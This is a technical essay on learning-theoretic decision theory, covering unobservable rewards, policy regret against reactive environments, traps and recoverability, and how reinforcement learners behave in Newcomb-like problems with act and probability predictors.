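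Preferences like this are common. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice usually doesn't see the result when it happens, and she may never see it.

A natural fix is to replace the unseen reward with the agent's expectation of it, given what the agent has seen. Kosoy shows that this leaves expected utility unchanged but can conceal a failure to learn. In a version of Kosoy's example, one of two switches lights a lamp in a sealed room. Lighting the lamp is worth 1 per round to the agent, but nothing the agent will ever observe depends on it. If both wirings are equally likely, the agent can expect 1/2 per round whatever it does. An agent that knew the wiring would get 1, so the regret is 1/2 per round forever. After the substitution, each switch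 counts as worth 1/2, even for an agent that knows the wiring. The calculated regret is therefore zero, although the original agent has learned nothing about the wiring.

Kosoy's main answer is to exclude the sealed room. Kosoy defines a state of the world by the observations that would follow from each course of action the agent might take, and allows rewards to depend only on these states. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, the agent can perform an experiment whose average result equals the reward at the moment the experiment began.

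The experiment may set the agent back. In one of Kosoy's examples, a paperclip maker shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to check its work, but this ruins the metal's shape, so it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time. In another, a robot has to sort balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but it must experiment to find out which metal is heavier. Kosoy proves a bound on regret for problems like the robot's, where the agent sees the state but doesn't know what it is worth. The proof assumes that the agent can't make irreversible mistakes and that the experiments finish within a limited time on average.

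This deals with feedback that is late or hard to get, but not with feedback that never comes. Kosoy doubts that completely unobservable rewards are worth studying, and compares having them to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything. The same essay raises the more serious case of death. A bodyguard robot might have good reason to block a bullet with its own body, although it will never observe whether the person survived. People who buy life insurance are in a similar position. Kosoy considers several repairs, including one that gives up learnability and another that relies on an advisor who knows where the dangers are. Four years later, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed utility over unobserved things as a key problem.

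Kosoy's other answer concerns an AI system that acts for a user. Regret is now measured against an agent that has all of the user's knowledge, rather than one that knows the true environment. If the user doesn't know which switch lights the lamp, that agent also expects 1/2 per round, and the system has no regret. If the user installed the wiring, the comparison agent gets 1 per round, and the system can catch up by asking the user. The problem becomes learnable, but only because it now takes the user's beliefs as given. The user is also an agent and has no one else to ask, so Wei Dai's question applies to the user's beliefs about the lamp as it did to the system's.

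### What Demski accepts

Demski agrees with Kosoy enough to want to scrap "static" decision theory in favour of a learning-theoretic approach. Demski's reply to Wei Dai centred on a question Wei Dai had once asked. Expected utility theory tells people to act as if they were maximising expected utility, but what should people do if they find that they have no prior and no utility function?

Demski concludes that a theory of rationality should be about how an agent adjusts its position. Wald's result about Bayes solutions, for example, describes where an agent ends up if it keeps replacing its decision rule with one that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Demski suggests studying the replacements themselves, which an agent can start making before it has a prior.

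This is a broader programme than Kosoy's argument requires. Kosoy wants a criterion for successful learning, usually a bound on regret, and judges algorithms by whether they meet it. Demski is less sure which notion of regret is right. Demski also thinks that, as in Savage's theory, some notion of rationality can be studied without assuming that utility is observable, and so still considers the lamp in the sealed room a legitimate topic.

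### Judging decision theories by success

Some philosophers also judge decision theories by their results, but without asking how agents acquire their beliefs. An early example is David Gauthier, who proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, except that the theorist uses thought experiments.

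An experimenter who varies the act in Newcomb's problem and holds the prediction fixed will favour taking both boxes, while one who varies the agent's decision theory will favour a theory that recommends taking only one box. Greene thinks people are really arguing about which to vary, and that treating the dispute as one about definitions of expected utility is a distraction.

Greene stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the objective chances, so that false beliefs don't affect the results. Greene argues that it would be absurd to expect a flu treatment to cure patients who only think they have the flu. The stipulation is reasonable for comparing theories given accurate beliefs, but it removes the learning problem. It excludes the agent that alternated between buttons and so misled itself about the reactive host.

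A learning problem still arises in Greene's discussion of Christopher Meacham's theory, under which agents should follow the overall strategy that would have looked best on their initial beliefs, before any evidence. Suppose the predictor makes its prediction at noon on July 1, 2017. If an agent counts only what its strategy causes, adopting a one-boxing strategy can earn it the $1,000,000 only if the prediction hasn't been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, the strategy is worth adopting if the agent thinks the probability of this is above 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 it gives up. But an agent with no evidence has no sensible way to assign probabilities to what time it is. Greene thinks such beliefs may be impossible to specify, which is close to Kosoy's complaint about beliefs that no agent could have acquired.

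Greene also denies that the wealth of one-boxers shows evidential decision theory is right, because its success does not carry over to other problems. In the *transparent* version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. Evidential and causal theorists alike would take both boxes, so an accurate predictor usually leaves the million out. In the *smoking lesion* problem, a medical condition causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. On the usual analysis, an evidential theorist gives up smoking because it is a bad sign, and loses the pleasure without reducing the risk of cancer.

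| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Usually $1,000 | Usually $1,000 | Smokes, at no extra risk |
| Evidential decision theory | Usually $1,000,000 | Usually $1,000 | Gives up smoking for nothing |
| The kind of theory Greene wants | Usually $1,000,000 | Usually $1,000,000 | Smokes, at no extra risk |

Which established theory does better on average depends on how often each problem comes up. Suppose an agent faces only Newcomb's original problem and the smoking lesion, and smoking is worth $5,000 to it. Compared with causal decision theory, evidential decision theory gains about $999,000 each time the agent faces Newcomb's problem and loses $5,000 each time it faces the smoking lesion. Evidential decision theory therefore does better on average if more than about one problem in 200 is Newcomb's.

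Greene suspects that no theory is best in every suitable experiment, even after excluding experiments that reward or punish agents for the theory they hold. If a demon kills everyone who uses causal decision theory, that isn't evidence against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who take a drug isn't evidence against the drug.

Kosoy wants guarantees that don't depend on how common each problem is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a Bayesian agent does well on average over the universes in its prior, but people observe only one universe. A learner should therefore do well in each environment in the class. Kosoy takes human history as a hint that this is possible, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, and they turned out to be able to write code and design rockets. The hint is weak because it doesn't identify the class of environments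 in which people do well. A guarantee for each environment in a class also doesn't cover environments outside it, such as the reactive host when the class contains only fixed payout rates.

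## Environments that respond to past actions

Guarantees that cover a whole class of environments are harder to get when the environments react to the agent's past actions. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

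### A hundred rounds against tit-for-tat

*Tit-for-tat* is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. An agent that always defects against it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. An agent that always cooperates gets 300.

External regret gives the defector a perfect score. Tit-for-tat cooperated once and then defected 99 times, and against exactly those moves, constant cooperation would have earned only 3. Policy regret instead asks what the agent would have earned if it had cooperated from the start and tit-for-tat had responded to that. In the notation used earlier for external regret,

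policy regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

External regret instead uses rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) in the first sum, so it replaces only the latest action and not the whole history. If the agent randomises, both measures use expected rewards.

| Play over 100 rounds | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 250 | 50 | 50 |
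| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 302 | 198 | −2 |

This version of policy regret can be negative because it compares the agent only with fixed actions, and a policy that varies its actions can do better than all of them. A larger comparison class would make the standard more demanding.

Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low external regret either by earning more or by provoking the environment into behaviour that makes every alternative look just as bad, which is how constant defection achieves it.

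Low policy regret does not imply low external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some environments the two are incompatible. Tit-for-tat is one such environment. If tit-for-tat's moves are held fixed, each round in which the agent cooperates adds at least 1 to its shortfall from constant defection, so it can keep external regret low only by defecting nearly always. Keeping policy regret low requires the agent to cooperate nearly always.

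The paper's own example is less convincing. An agent earns 1/2 for repeating an action it took in both of the last two rounds, 1 for switching after such a run, and 0 if its last two actions differed. Always repeating one action earns 1/2 a round but has high external regret, since a different action would have earned 1 in nearly every round. As the paper describes the game, however, an agent that repeatedly plays left, left, right, right also averages 1/2, and it does well by both measures. The theorem is still true, because no strategy does well by both measures against tit-for-tat.

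The conflict depends on how sharply the opponent reacts. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm *stable* if changing the other player's last few actions barely alters the probabilities of its next action. They show that if both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. Tit-for-tat is about as unstable as a strategy can be, because changing the other player's last action reverses its next move.

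### First moves that settle everything

Policy regret is a better measure of success, but no learner can guarantee low policy regret if there are no limits on how the environment may react. The usual aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. Arora and colleagues rule out a guarantee of sublinear policy regret with an environment that responds only to the agent's first move. They state the result for losses between 0 and 1, which become rewards when subtracted from 1.

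Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, left or right, in each of 1,000 rounds. Either button gives a reward of 1 in the first round. If the agent presses left in that round, both buttons give 0 in every later round. If it presses right, both give 1 in every later round. A second environment is the same except that left and right are swapped.

The agent doesn't know which of the two environments it faces. Whatever method it uses, it must press one of the buttons with probability at least 1/2 in the first round. In the environment where that button is the mistake, its expected loss is at least half of the remaining 999 rewards, so its policy regret is at least 499.5. With a million rounds, this lower bound would be about 500,000. Its external regret is zero in both cases, because the two buttons give the same reward within any one round.

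A move like this, which permanently puts the best rewards out of reach, is a *trap*. Every learner fails in this example, even though the class contains only two environments, including the true one, both are deterministic, and neither depends directly on the agent's policy. The agent learns which environment it is in during round two, when it can no longer use that information.

The corresponding decision problem is easy. An agent that thinks left is the trap with probability 0.9 should press right, for an expected total of 1 + 0.9 × 999 = 900.1. So the agent has a best choice given its prior, although no learning method does well in both environments. Anyone who thinks a decision problem makes sense only as part of a learning problem must either call this choice meaningless or accept a standard of success weaker than sublinear policy regret.

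Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that causes difficulty without using traps. It targets EXP3, a widely used algorithm that keeps a probability for each action and shifts probability towards actions that have done well. The adversary repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability with which EXP3 is about to choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing each action about equally often, and with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. Repeating either action would have lost very little per round in the long run. This adversary works out the probabilities from past play, but a predictor that could read the policy could set the same losses.

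### Environments with short memories

The obvious remedy is to limit how many past actions the environment can react to. An environment has *memory m* if the reward in each round depends only on the present action and the m actions before it. An oblivious environment has memory 0. Tit-for-tat has memory 1, and so does the host who fills the opaque box if the agent took one box in the previous round.

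Arora and colleagues convert an ordinary algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret against such an environment. The new algorithm divides the rounds into blocks of length τ, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, it gets an action from the old algorithm and repeats it for the whole block. At the end, it feeds the block's average reward back to the old algorithm as the reward for a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment behaves exactly as it would if the agent had always played that action.

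Tit-for-tat shows why this helps:

| | Agent cooperated just before | Agent defected just before |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for 1 round | 3 | 0 |
| Defect for 1 round | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate for 10 rounds | 30 | 27 |
| Defect for 10 rounds | 14 | 10 |

An algorithm that minimises external regret learns to defect in single rounds, because defection earns more in both columns, but it learns to cooperate in blocks of ten, where cooperation earns more in both. Blocks of three would be long enough for it to learn to cooperate.

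Longer blocks have a cost, because the old algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. Let R(J) be its external regret over J rounds. Then for rewards between 0 and 1,

policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

The first term is the old algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by the block length. The second accounts for the m rounds at the start of each block in which the environment is still reacting to actions from the previous block. The last covers any rounds left over at the end.

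Many algorithms have external regret proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. Taking R(J) = √J for simplicity, the first term becomes √(τT). It grows with τ while the second shrinks, and they balance, apart from the factor m, when τ is T^(1/3). The bound is then

T^(2/3) + mT^(2/3) + T^(1/3)

With a million rounds and a memory of 1, the algorithm uses 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds, and its policy regret is at most 20,100, or about 0.02 per round. With a thousand rounds, the bound is 210, or 0.21 per round. More generally, external regret of order T^q becomes policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). The algorithm doesn't need to know the environment's memory m, but the guarantee applies only once the blocks are longer than m, so an environment with a longer memory requires more rounds.

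The idea of trying one course of action for a while predates policy regret. In *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?*, De Farias and Megiddo (2003) studied algorithms that choose among "experts", strategies that recommend actions. Earlier methods converged to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas theirs could induce cooperation. In a follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, they explain that the difference comes from following each expert for many consecutive rounds, which gives the agent time to see how the environment reacts.

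### Why switching is expensive

A policy regret of order T^(2/3) is much worse than one of order √T. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) shows that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) by more than logarithmic factors.

In one example, the environment reacts to the agent only by charging it 1 whenever it changes its action. The payouts follow a schedule fixed in advance. This environment has memory 1, since the charge depends only on the present action and the previous one. The reaction is mild, and many real choices involve something like it, such as the cost of ending a contract with one financial adviser and negotiating with another.

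Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) had already given the intuition in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. Suppose the rewards of two actions drift up and down together, but one action's reward is always slightly higher. An agent that sees only the reward of the action it takes learns nothing about the difference by repeating that action, because it can't separate the action's quality from the drift. It has to switch actions and look for a jump in the reward.

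Now suppose the difference is T^(−1/3) per round, which is 0.01 when T is a million. Detecting this difference in noisy data takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, ignoring constant factors, and the agent loses 1 with each switch, or 10,000 in total. If it switches much less often, it can't tell which action is better and risks losing 0.01 a round for a million rounds, which is also 10,000.

The 2013 argument by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the rewards drift outside any fixed range, so the result might have depended on this. Keeping the rewards between 0 and 1 is difficult. An ordinary random walk drifts too far. If the random part shared by all the actions' rewards is instead drawn afresh each round, it averages out, and the agent can compare the actions with hardly any switching. Dekel and colleagues use a random walk that takes steps on many time scales at once. For example, the value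 in round 180 equals the value in round 176 plus a small random step, and the value in round 176 equals the value in round 160 plus another such step. Over T rounds, no value is the sum of more than about log₂ T steps, so the walk stays within range. Neighbouring rounds still share enough of their history to hide the difference between the actions from an agent that doesn't switch.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since settled the logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of actions, the best achievable regret is proportional to (T / log T)^(2/3), so repeating one action throughout each block is slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within a block and gives the most weight to rewards just before and after a switch, when the drift has had the least time to affect them. Ignoring constants, this reduces regret by a factor of about 5 or 6 at a million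 rounds, but the constants are large.

An agent that sees the reward every action would have given in each round can reduce regret with switching costs to order √T, but *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) shows that this fails for memory-1 environments in general. In the paper's construction, the reward for an action arrives one round late. The agent sees what reward each current option would give after the action it took last round, but not what reward each would give if it had acted differently last round. It needs this missing information and still has to act differently to get it.

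### Opponents that respond to a whole strategy

Fixed actions are a weak standard of comparison, because in most interesting problems the agent moves through different situations and needs a policy that handles all of them. *Markov games* extend Markov decision processes to several players, so the next state depends on what everyone does. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study a learner that plays such a game in episodes of H steps. The learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the opponent responds with its own. Similarly, when a government sets tax rates, citizens may respond by moving out of state.

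The opponent may respond to the learner's present policy as well as to past ones, so these games overlap with policy-dependent environments. Memory is now measured in policies, and an opponent with memory 1 responds only to the present one.

If the opponent's memory is unlimited, it can make the learner's first policy a trap, and regret is again proportional to T. Limiting its memory is no longer enough, because even an opponent that ignores the learner can be hard to play against if its behaviour changes from episode to episode. The learner doesn't know which of the opponent's policies it is facing. With A actions per step, H steps per episode and H states, regret can be of order √(A^H · T). For two actions and 20 steps, that is about 1,000 × √T, which is smaller than T only after about a million episodes.

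Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to be *stationary*, meaning that it always responds by the same rule. Even then, the learner may have to try every policy. A deterministic policy specifies an action for each state at each step, so with 2 actions, 4 states and 5 steps there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million. If the opponent can respond to each of these arbitrarily, the learner cannot infer the response to one policy from the response to another, even when the two differ in only a single state. The learner's regret is then at least proportional to the smaller of T and the number of policies.

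Nguyen-Tang and Arora solve this by assuming that the opponent is *consistent*. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, a consistent opponent responds to both in the same way there. In the small example, the learner then has only 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 responses to learn instead of a million. Under this assumption, their algorithms have policy regret of order √T. When the opponent's memory is longer than 1, the consistency condition applies to sequences of policies, and the regret bound also depends on how rarely the learner reaches the least-visited situations.

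This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, because the payouts in that proof drift over time and a stationary opponent's responses don't. The learner needs very few switches because it can keep each policy for a long stretch, discard the first few episodes of each, when the opponent is still adjusting, and still compare results from different stretches.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents because playing optimally against a known strategy requires it. That seems wrong for an opponent that plans ahead. Suppose another driver at a fork can take either of two bridges and prefers the one where the learner's car gives way. Two of the learner's policies might be identical at the fork but give way at different bridges. The driver's best choice at the fork then depends on which policy the learner uses, but a consistent opponent would have to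 make the same choice against both. Consistency also excludes drivers who see the car yield at one junction and start cutting it off at others. The learner's √T guarantee therefore relies on an assumption that rules out reputation and foresight, two of the main reasons to care how an opponent responds.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to learners that see only signals of the true state, as a trader sees prices but not other traders' positions. For a fixed game, regret is again of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It also grows with the square root of the *Eluder dimension* d, which measures roughly how many policies in a row can each reveal an error that data from the earlier policies had not ruled out.

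The algorithm selects the most favourable model that still fits the data and plays the best policy for that model. It keeps the policy for a block of episodes and discards the first few episodes of each block. The maximum block length doubles each time, but the algorithm ends a block early if the new data contradict the model. Without this test, a learner could keep using a mistaken model for a number of episodes proportional to T.

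The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The opponent has a bounded memory and a fixed rule of response.
- Its response at each step changes only slightly if the learner's expected behaviour at that step changes slightly.
- Differences between possible worlds show up within a short run of the learner's observations.
- The true model is among the learner's hypotheses, and no hypothesis gives extremely low probability to anything that might happen.

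The second assumption is similar to consistency but smoother, and the driver at the fork violates it too. Arora can relax the first assumption. If the influence of old policies fades by a factor γ with each episode, the learner can wait longer after each change, for about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. With γ = 0.9 and T = 1,000,000 episodes, the wait is about 145 episodes. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

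Arora also proves that no algorithm can achieve regret below order √(dT) in general. The proof uses a game in which the learner picks one of d routes, one route is slightly better than the others, and the opponent always does the same thing. The difficulty therefore comes from the ordinary statistical problem of finding the best route, and an opponent that satisfies the assumptions doesn't make regret grow faster with T. The upper and lower bounds don't match in their dependence on the length of an episode or the opponent's memory. They also cover only how much data the learner needs, and computing the plan can be intractable even when the learner knows the true model.

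### Mistakes an agent can recover from

An early mistake may do no lasting harm if the environment has a short memory, but also for other reasons. In an ordinary Markov decision process, for example, an action can have long-lasting effects, yet the agent may always be able to return to a good state. Some researchers have therefore tried to define recovery directly.

De Farias and Megiddo do this by defining an expert's value as the average reward it can secure from any point onward, whatever happened before. More exactly, an expert achieves the value μ if, after every possible history, its expected average reward over the next s rounds is at least μ − c/s^β, for some constant c and some positive power β. They reject the obvious definition, the average reward an agent would get by following the expert from the start, because in some environments every non-trivial learner must commit "fatal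 mistakes" while finding out what the experts are worth.

Constant cooperation achieves 3 against tit-for-tat. At worst the agent has just defected, so it gets 0 in the next round and 3 in each round after that, for an average of 3 − 3/s over s rounds. A *grim* opponent cooperates until the agent's first defection and then defects forever. After that defection, constant cooperation has a value of 0 and constant defection has a value of 1. The algorithm is guaranteed to do about as well as the best expert in the long run, but against the grim opponent this means only 1 a round, although an agent that never defected would get 3. The guarantee still holds because it compares the algorithm with what the experts can achieve after the defection.

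Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, keep the more demanding standard and restrict the environment. They call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward can still be achieved after any finite sequence of actions. It is *value-stable* if recovery is also fast, meaning that after k bad actions, an agent that then learned how the environment works could catch up with one that had acted optimally all along, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k. Both conditions exclude traps but allow the environment to have a long memory.

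They prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best long-run average reward in each of them. The policy exploits its current hypothesis, occasionally tries another that could yield more reward, and drops any hypothesis that the evidence contradicts. A trial may lose reward, but the agent recovers fast enough that these losses don't affect the long-run average. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and Arora and colleagues describe the algorithm as intractable.

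The speed of recovery matters. In one of Ryabko and Hutter's examples, button *a* always gives a reward of 1. In the plain environment, button *b* never gives a reward. In each of the others, *b* gives a reward of 2 once the agent has pressed it more times in a row than it has pressed *a* in total, provided it has pressed *a* a minimum number of times that differs for each environment. No mistake is permanent here, because an agent that knew which environment it was in could always press *b* for long enough.

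An agent that has pressed *a* 1,000 times must press *b* 1,001 times in a row to find out whether it is in one of the better environments with a minimum of 1,000 or less. If *b* still yields nothing, the agent has earned 1,000 in 2,001 rounds, about half of what it would have earned from *a* alone. The minimum might be higher, so the agent has to repeat the experiment later on a larger scale. Its average in the plain environment repeatedly falls to about 1/2 if it keeps testing, but if it ever stops, it misses out on 2 a round for ever in some better environment.

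Removing the plain environment makes the class learnable, even though recovery in the others is still slow, because the agent can then keep testing until *b* yields a reward. Value-stability is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary, and Ryabko and Hutter leave open which conditions would be both. For environments with traps, they offer a weaker guarantee, that the agent will get at least the average reward it could still secure after the worst possible start. This is 1 a round against the grim opponent and 0 with the two buttons, where the first press determines all later rewards.

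All of these results assume some restriction on how the environment may react, and an agent often can't check that restriction safely. Suppose it has cooperated with an opponent for many rounds, the opponent has always cooperated too, and 1,000 rounds remain. Tit-for-tat and the grim opponent would have behaved identically so far, and one defection would tell them apart. Against tit-for-tat, the agent loses 1 point by defecting once, because it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Against the grim opponent, it loses at least 1,996 points, because it can get at most 1,004 from the remaining rounds instead of 3,000. The agent has to rely on its existing beliefs about the opponent to decide whether to defect. Kosoy's weaker requirement allows for such beliefs, since it lets parts of the prior be unlearnable, but then learning theory doesn't explain where they should come from.

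## Environments that respond to the policy itself

A predictor can respond to the policy that will produce an action, whereas tit-for-tat can retaliate only after the agent has defected. Bell and colleagues call environments that respond to the policy *Newcomblike decision processes*. The reward and the next state depend on the current state s and the action a, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, but also directly on π, the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The reward R(s, a, π) is defined even for actions that π never selects, so we can ask what reward an agent that is certain to take one box would get for taking both.

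*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a related model, in which a "dependence function" turns the agent's policy into policies for other parts of the environment. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is the only such part. Bell and colleagues don't make game theory's usual assumption that these other parts respond rationally. For example, drivers who meet a cautious car may misjudge the small chance of a crash, and a Newcomblike process can represent whatever they do.

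Most of Bell and colleagues' results assume that rewards change continuously with the policy. Without this assumption, there may be no best policy. Suppose the clear box always holds 1, and a host puts 10 in the opaque box if the agent's probability p of one-boxing is above 1/2, and nothing otherwise. For p above 1/2, the agent's average reward is 11 − p, which keeps rising as p falls toward 1/2 but drops sharply at 1/2 itself, so no value of p is best. Bell and colleagues think continuity is often realistic, because a predictor that can't read exact probabilities off a program can still run the program many times and count its choices.

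### Two predictors and the same boxes

With the same amounts, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing pays 11 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 1 otherwise. The agent one-boxes with probability p in each round.

An *act predictor* foresees what the agent will actually do, either because the agent doesn't randomise or because the predictor can foresee how the agent's coin will land. One-boxing then always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 1.

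A *probability predictor* knows p but not how the coin will land. It fills the box with probability p, independently of the coin. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 1.

| Probability p of one-boxing | Act predictor: one box / both | Probability predictor: one box / both | Average reward against either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 11 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 / 1 | 9 / 10 | 9.1 |
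| 0.5 | 10 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 10 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 |

The last column is the same for both predictors because 10p + (1 − p) and p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 1) both equal 1 + 9p. Each policy therefore does equally well against both predictors, and always one-boxing is the best policy.

A learner that compares actions nevertheless finds that one-boxing gives 9 more reward against the act predictor, while two-boxing gives 1 more against the probability predictor, whatever p is. If it faces the probability predictor, keeps updating its estimates and gradually shifts towards the action it estimates to be better, it will lower p from 0.9 to 0, and its average reward will fall from 9.1 to 1.

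Bell and colleagues' version has the same structure, with 5 in the clear box. They consider the probability predictor more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can choose pseudo-randomly and anyone with the source code can work out the probabilities. However, someone who also has the random-number generator's seed can predict the act itself, so the kind of predictor a system faces may depend on who has the seed.

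Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner comes to one-box therefore holds for the act predictor but is too strong for the probability predictor. Kosoy noted later in the discussion under Finnveden's essay that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits, and called a predictor that responds to probabilities a harder case because the agent would have trouble learning its rule from experience. Demski agreed that learning theory handles a perfect predictor well, even if the agent cares little about the future. This makes sense because the reward for one-boxing arrives in the same round.

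### Ratifiable policies

Philosophers had already recognized that one-boxing is unstable. Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision*, and in the second edition (1983) he added a requirement that agents should make decisions they can ratify once they have made them (Rabinowicz, 2012, *Ratifiability and stability*). Newcomb's problem had convinced him that evidential expected utility sometimes recommends the wrong act (Skyrms, 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*). He hoped the requirement would rule out such acts without bringing causal concepts into the theory.

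Skyrms makes the idea precise by combining the two formulas for expected value. Let

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B, K)

U(B | A) is what act B would be worth if the agent held the beliefs about the state K that it would have after deciding on A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. With a perfect predictor, only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent that has decided to one-box believes the opaque box is full, so it expects 10 from one-boxing and 11 from two-boxing. An agent that has decided to two-box believes the box is empty, so it expects 0 from one-boxing and 1 from two-boxing.

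For a learner, the policy corresponds to the decision, and each action drawn from it corresponds to the act. A policy is therefore ratifiable if every action drawn from it is optimal given how the environment responds to that policy.

Bell and colleagues prove by contradiction that value-based learners can converge only to such policies. Suppose a learner's policy converges to π, and π sometimes takes action *a* although action *b* would pay more in an environment responding to π. If the learner never stops trying both actions, its estimates of what each action pays will become accurate, because the environment will be responding to a policy very close to π. A learner that increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate will then stop taking *a*, so its policy can't have been converging to π. Q-learning and other standard update rules satisfy the conditions for this proof if the agent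 explores forever and its learning rates shrink appropriately.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes give equal rewards. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. An agent that stopped two-boxing after a few unlucky trials could therefore collect 10 a round indefinitely, while further exploration would reveal the reward of 11 and lead it away from one-boxing.

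Knowing one's own policy has a similar effect on an evidential theorist. Given p, the agent's act gives no further evidence about whether the probability predictor filled the box, so conditioning on the act yields the same 10p and 10p + 1. This is an exception to Finnveden's suggestion that learners without a model of the world end up with the evidential policy, at least if that policy is to one-box. It also resembles the defence of evidential theory that sophisticated agents can break the correlation between act and state by examining their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger argues that this defence works in some models of deliberation, so that evidential and causal theory agree more often than people had thought, though not always.

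A ratifiable policy can do much worse than the best available policy. The table below adds four more problems to Newcomb's, all with an environment that responds to the agent's probabilities but not to its act. In the coordination game, the other player draws its action from the agent's own policy, and both players get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b* and 0 if they differ. In the "narrow target" problem, action 1 always yields 1 more than action 2, but both payoffs are reduced by 100(x − 1/2)², where x is the probability of action 1. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent copies the agent's probabilities, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

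| Problem | Best policy | Average reward | Ratifiable policies | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box | 10 | Always two-box | 1 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Coordination game | Always *a* | 2 | Always *a*; always *b*; or *a* with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 0.67 |
| Narrow target | Action 1 with probability 0.505 | 0.50 | Always action 1 | −24 |
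| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same move | 0 | Each move with probability 1/3 | −3 |

In the last row, the only ratifiable policy is the worst one. An agent that always plays rock always draws, but it can't ratify this policy, because paper would beat an opponent who is sure to play rock. In the coordination game, a learner that has come to favor *b* will rarely get any reward from *a*, so it may keep choosing *b* and get only half the reward it could.

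### Why randomising matters

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's story Death in Damascus gives the agent a reason to randomise. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, and the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has chosen a city based on a prediction of the agent's policy, and the agent survives only if it is in the other city.

Let survival be worth 10 and let d be the probability that the agent stays in Damascus. If Death knows d and chooses Damascus with the same probability, staying has an expected value of 10(1 − d) and fleeing has an expected value of 10d, for an average of 20d(1 − d). This average is 5 at d = 1/2 and 0 if the agent is certain to stay or certain to flee. The best policy therefore has to randomise, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't.

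If Death can foresee the coin toss itself, every policy earns 0. Hiding the outcome is therefore worth 5 to this agent, whereas in Newcomb's problem hiding it made no difference to any policy's average reward.

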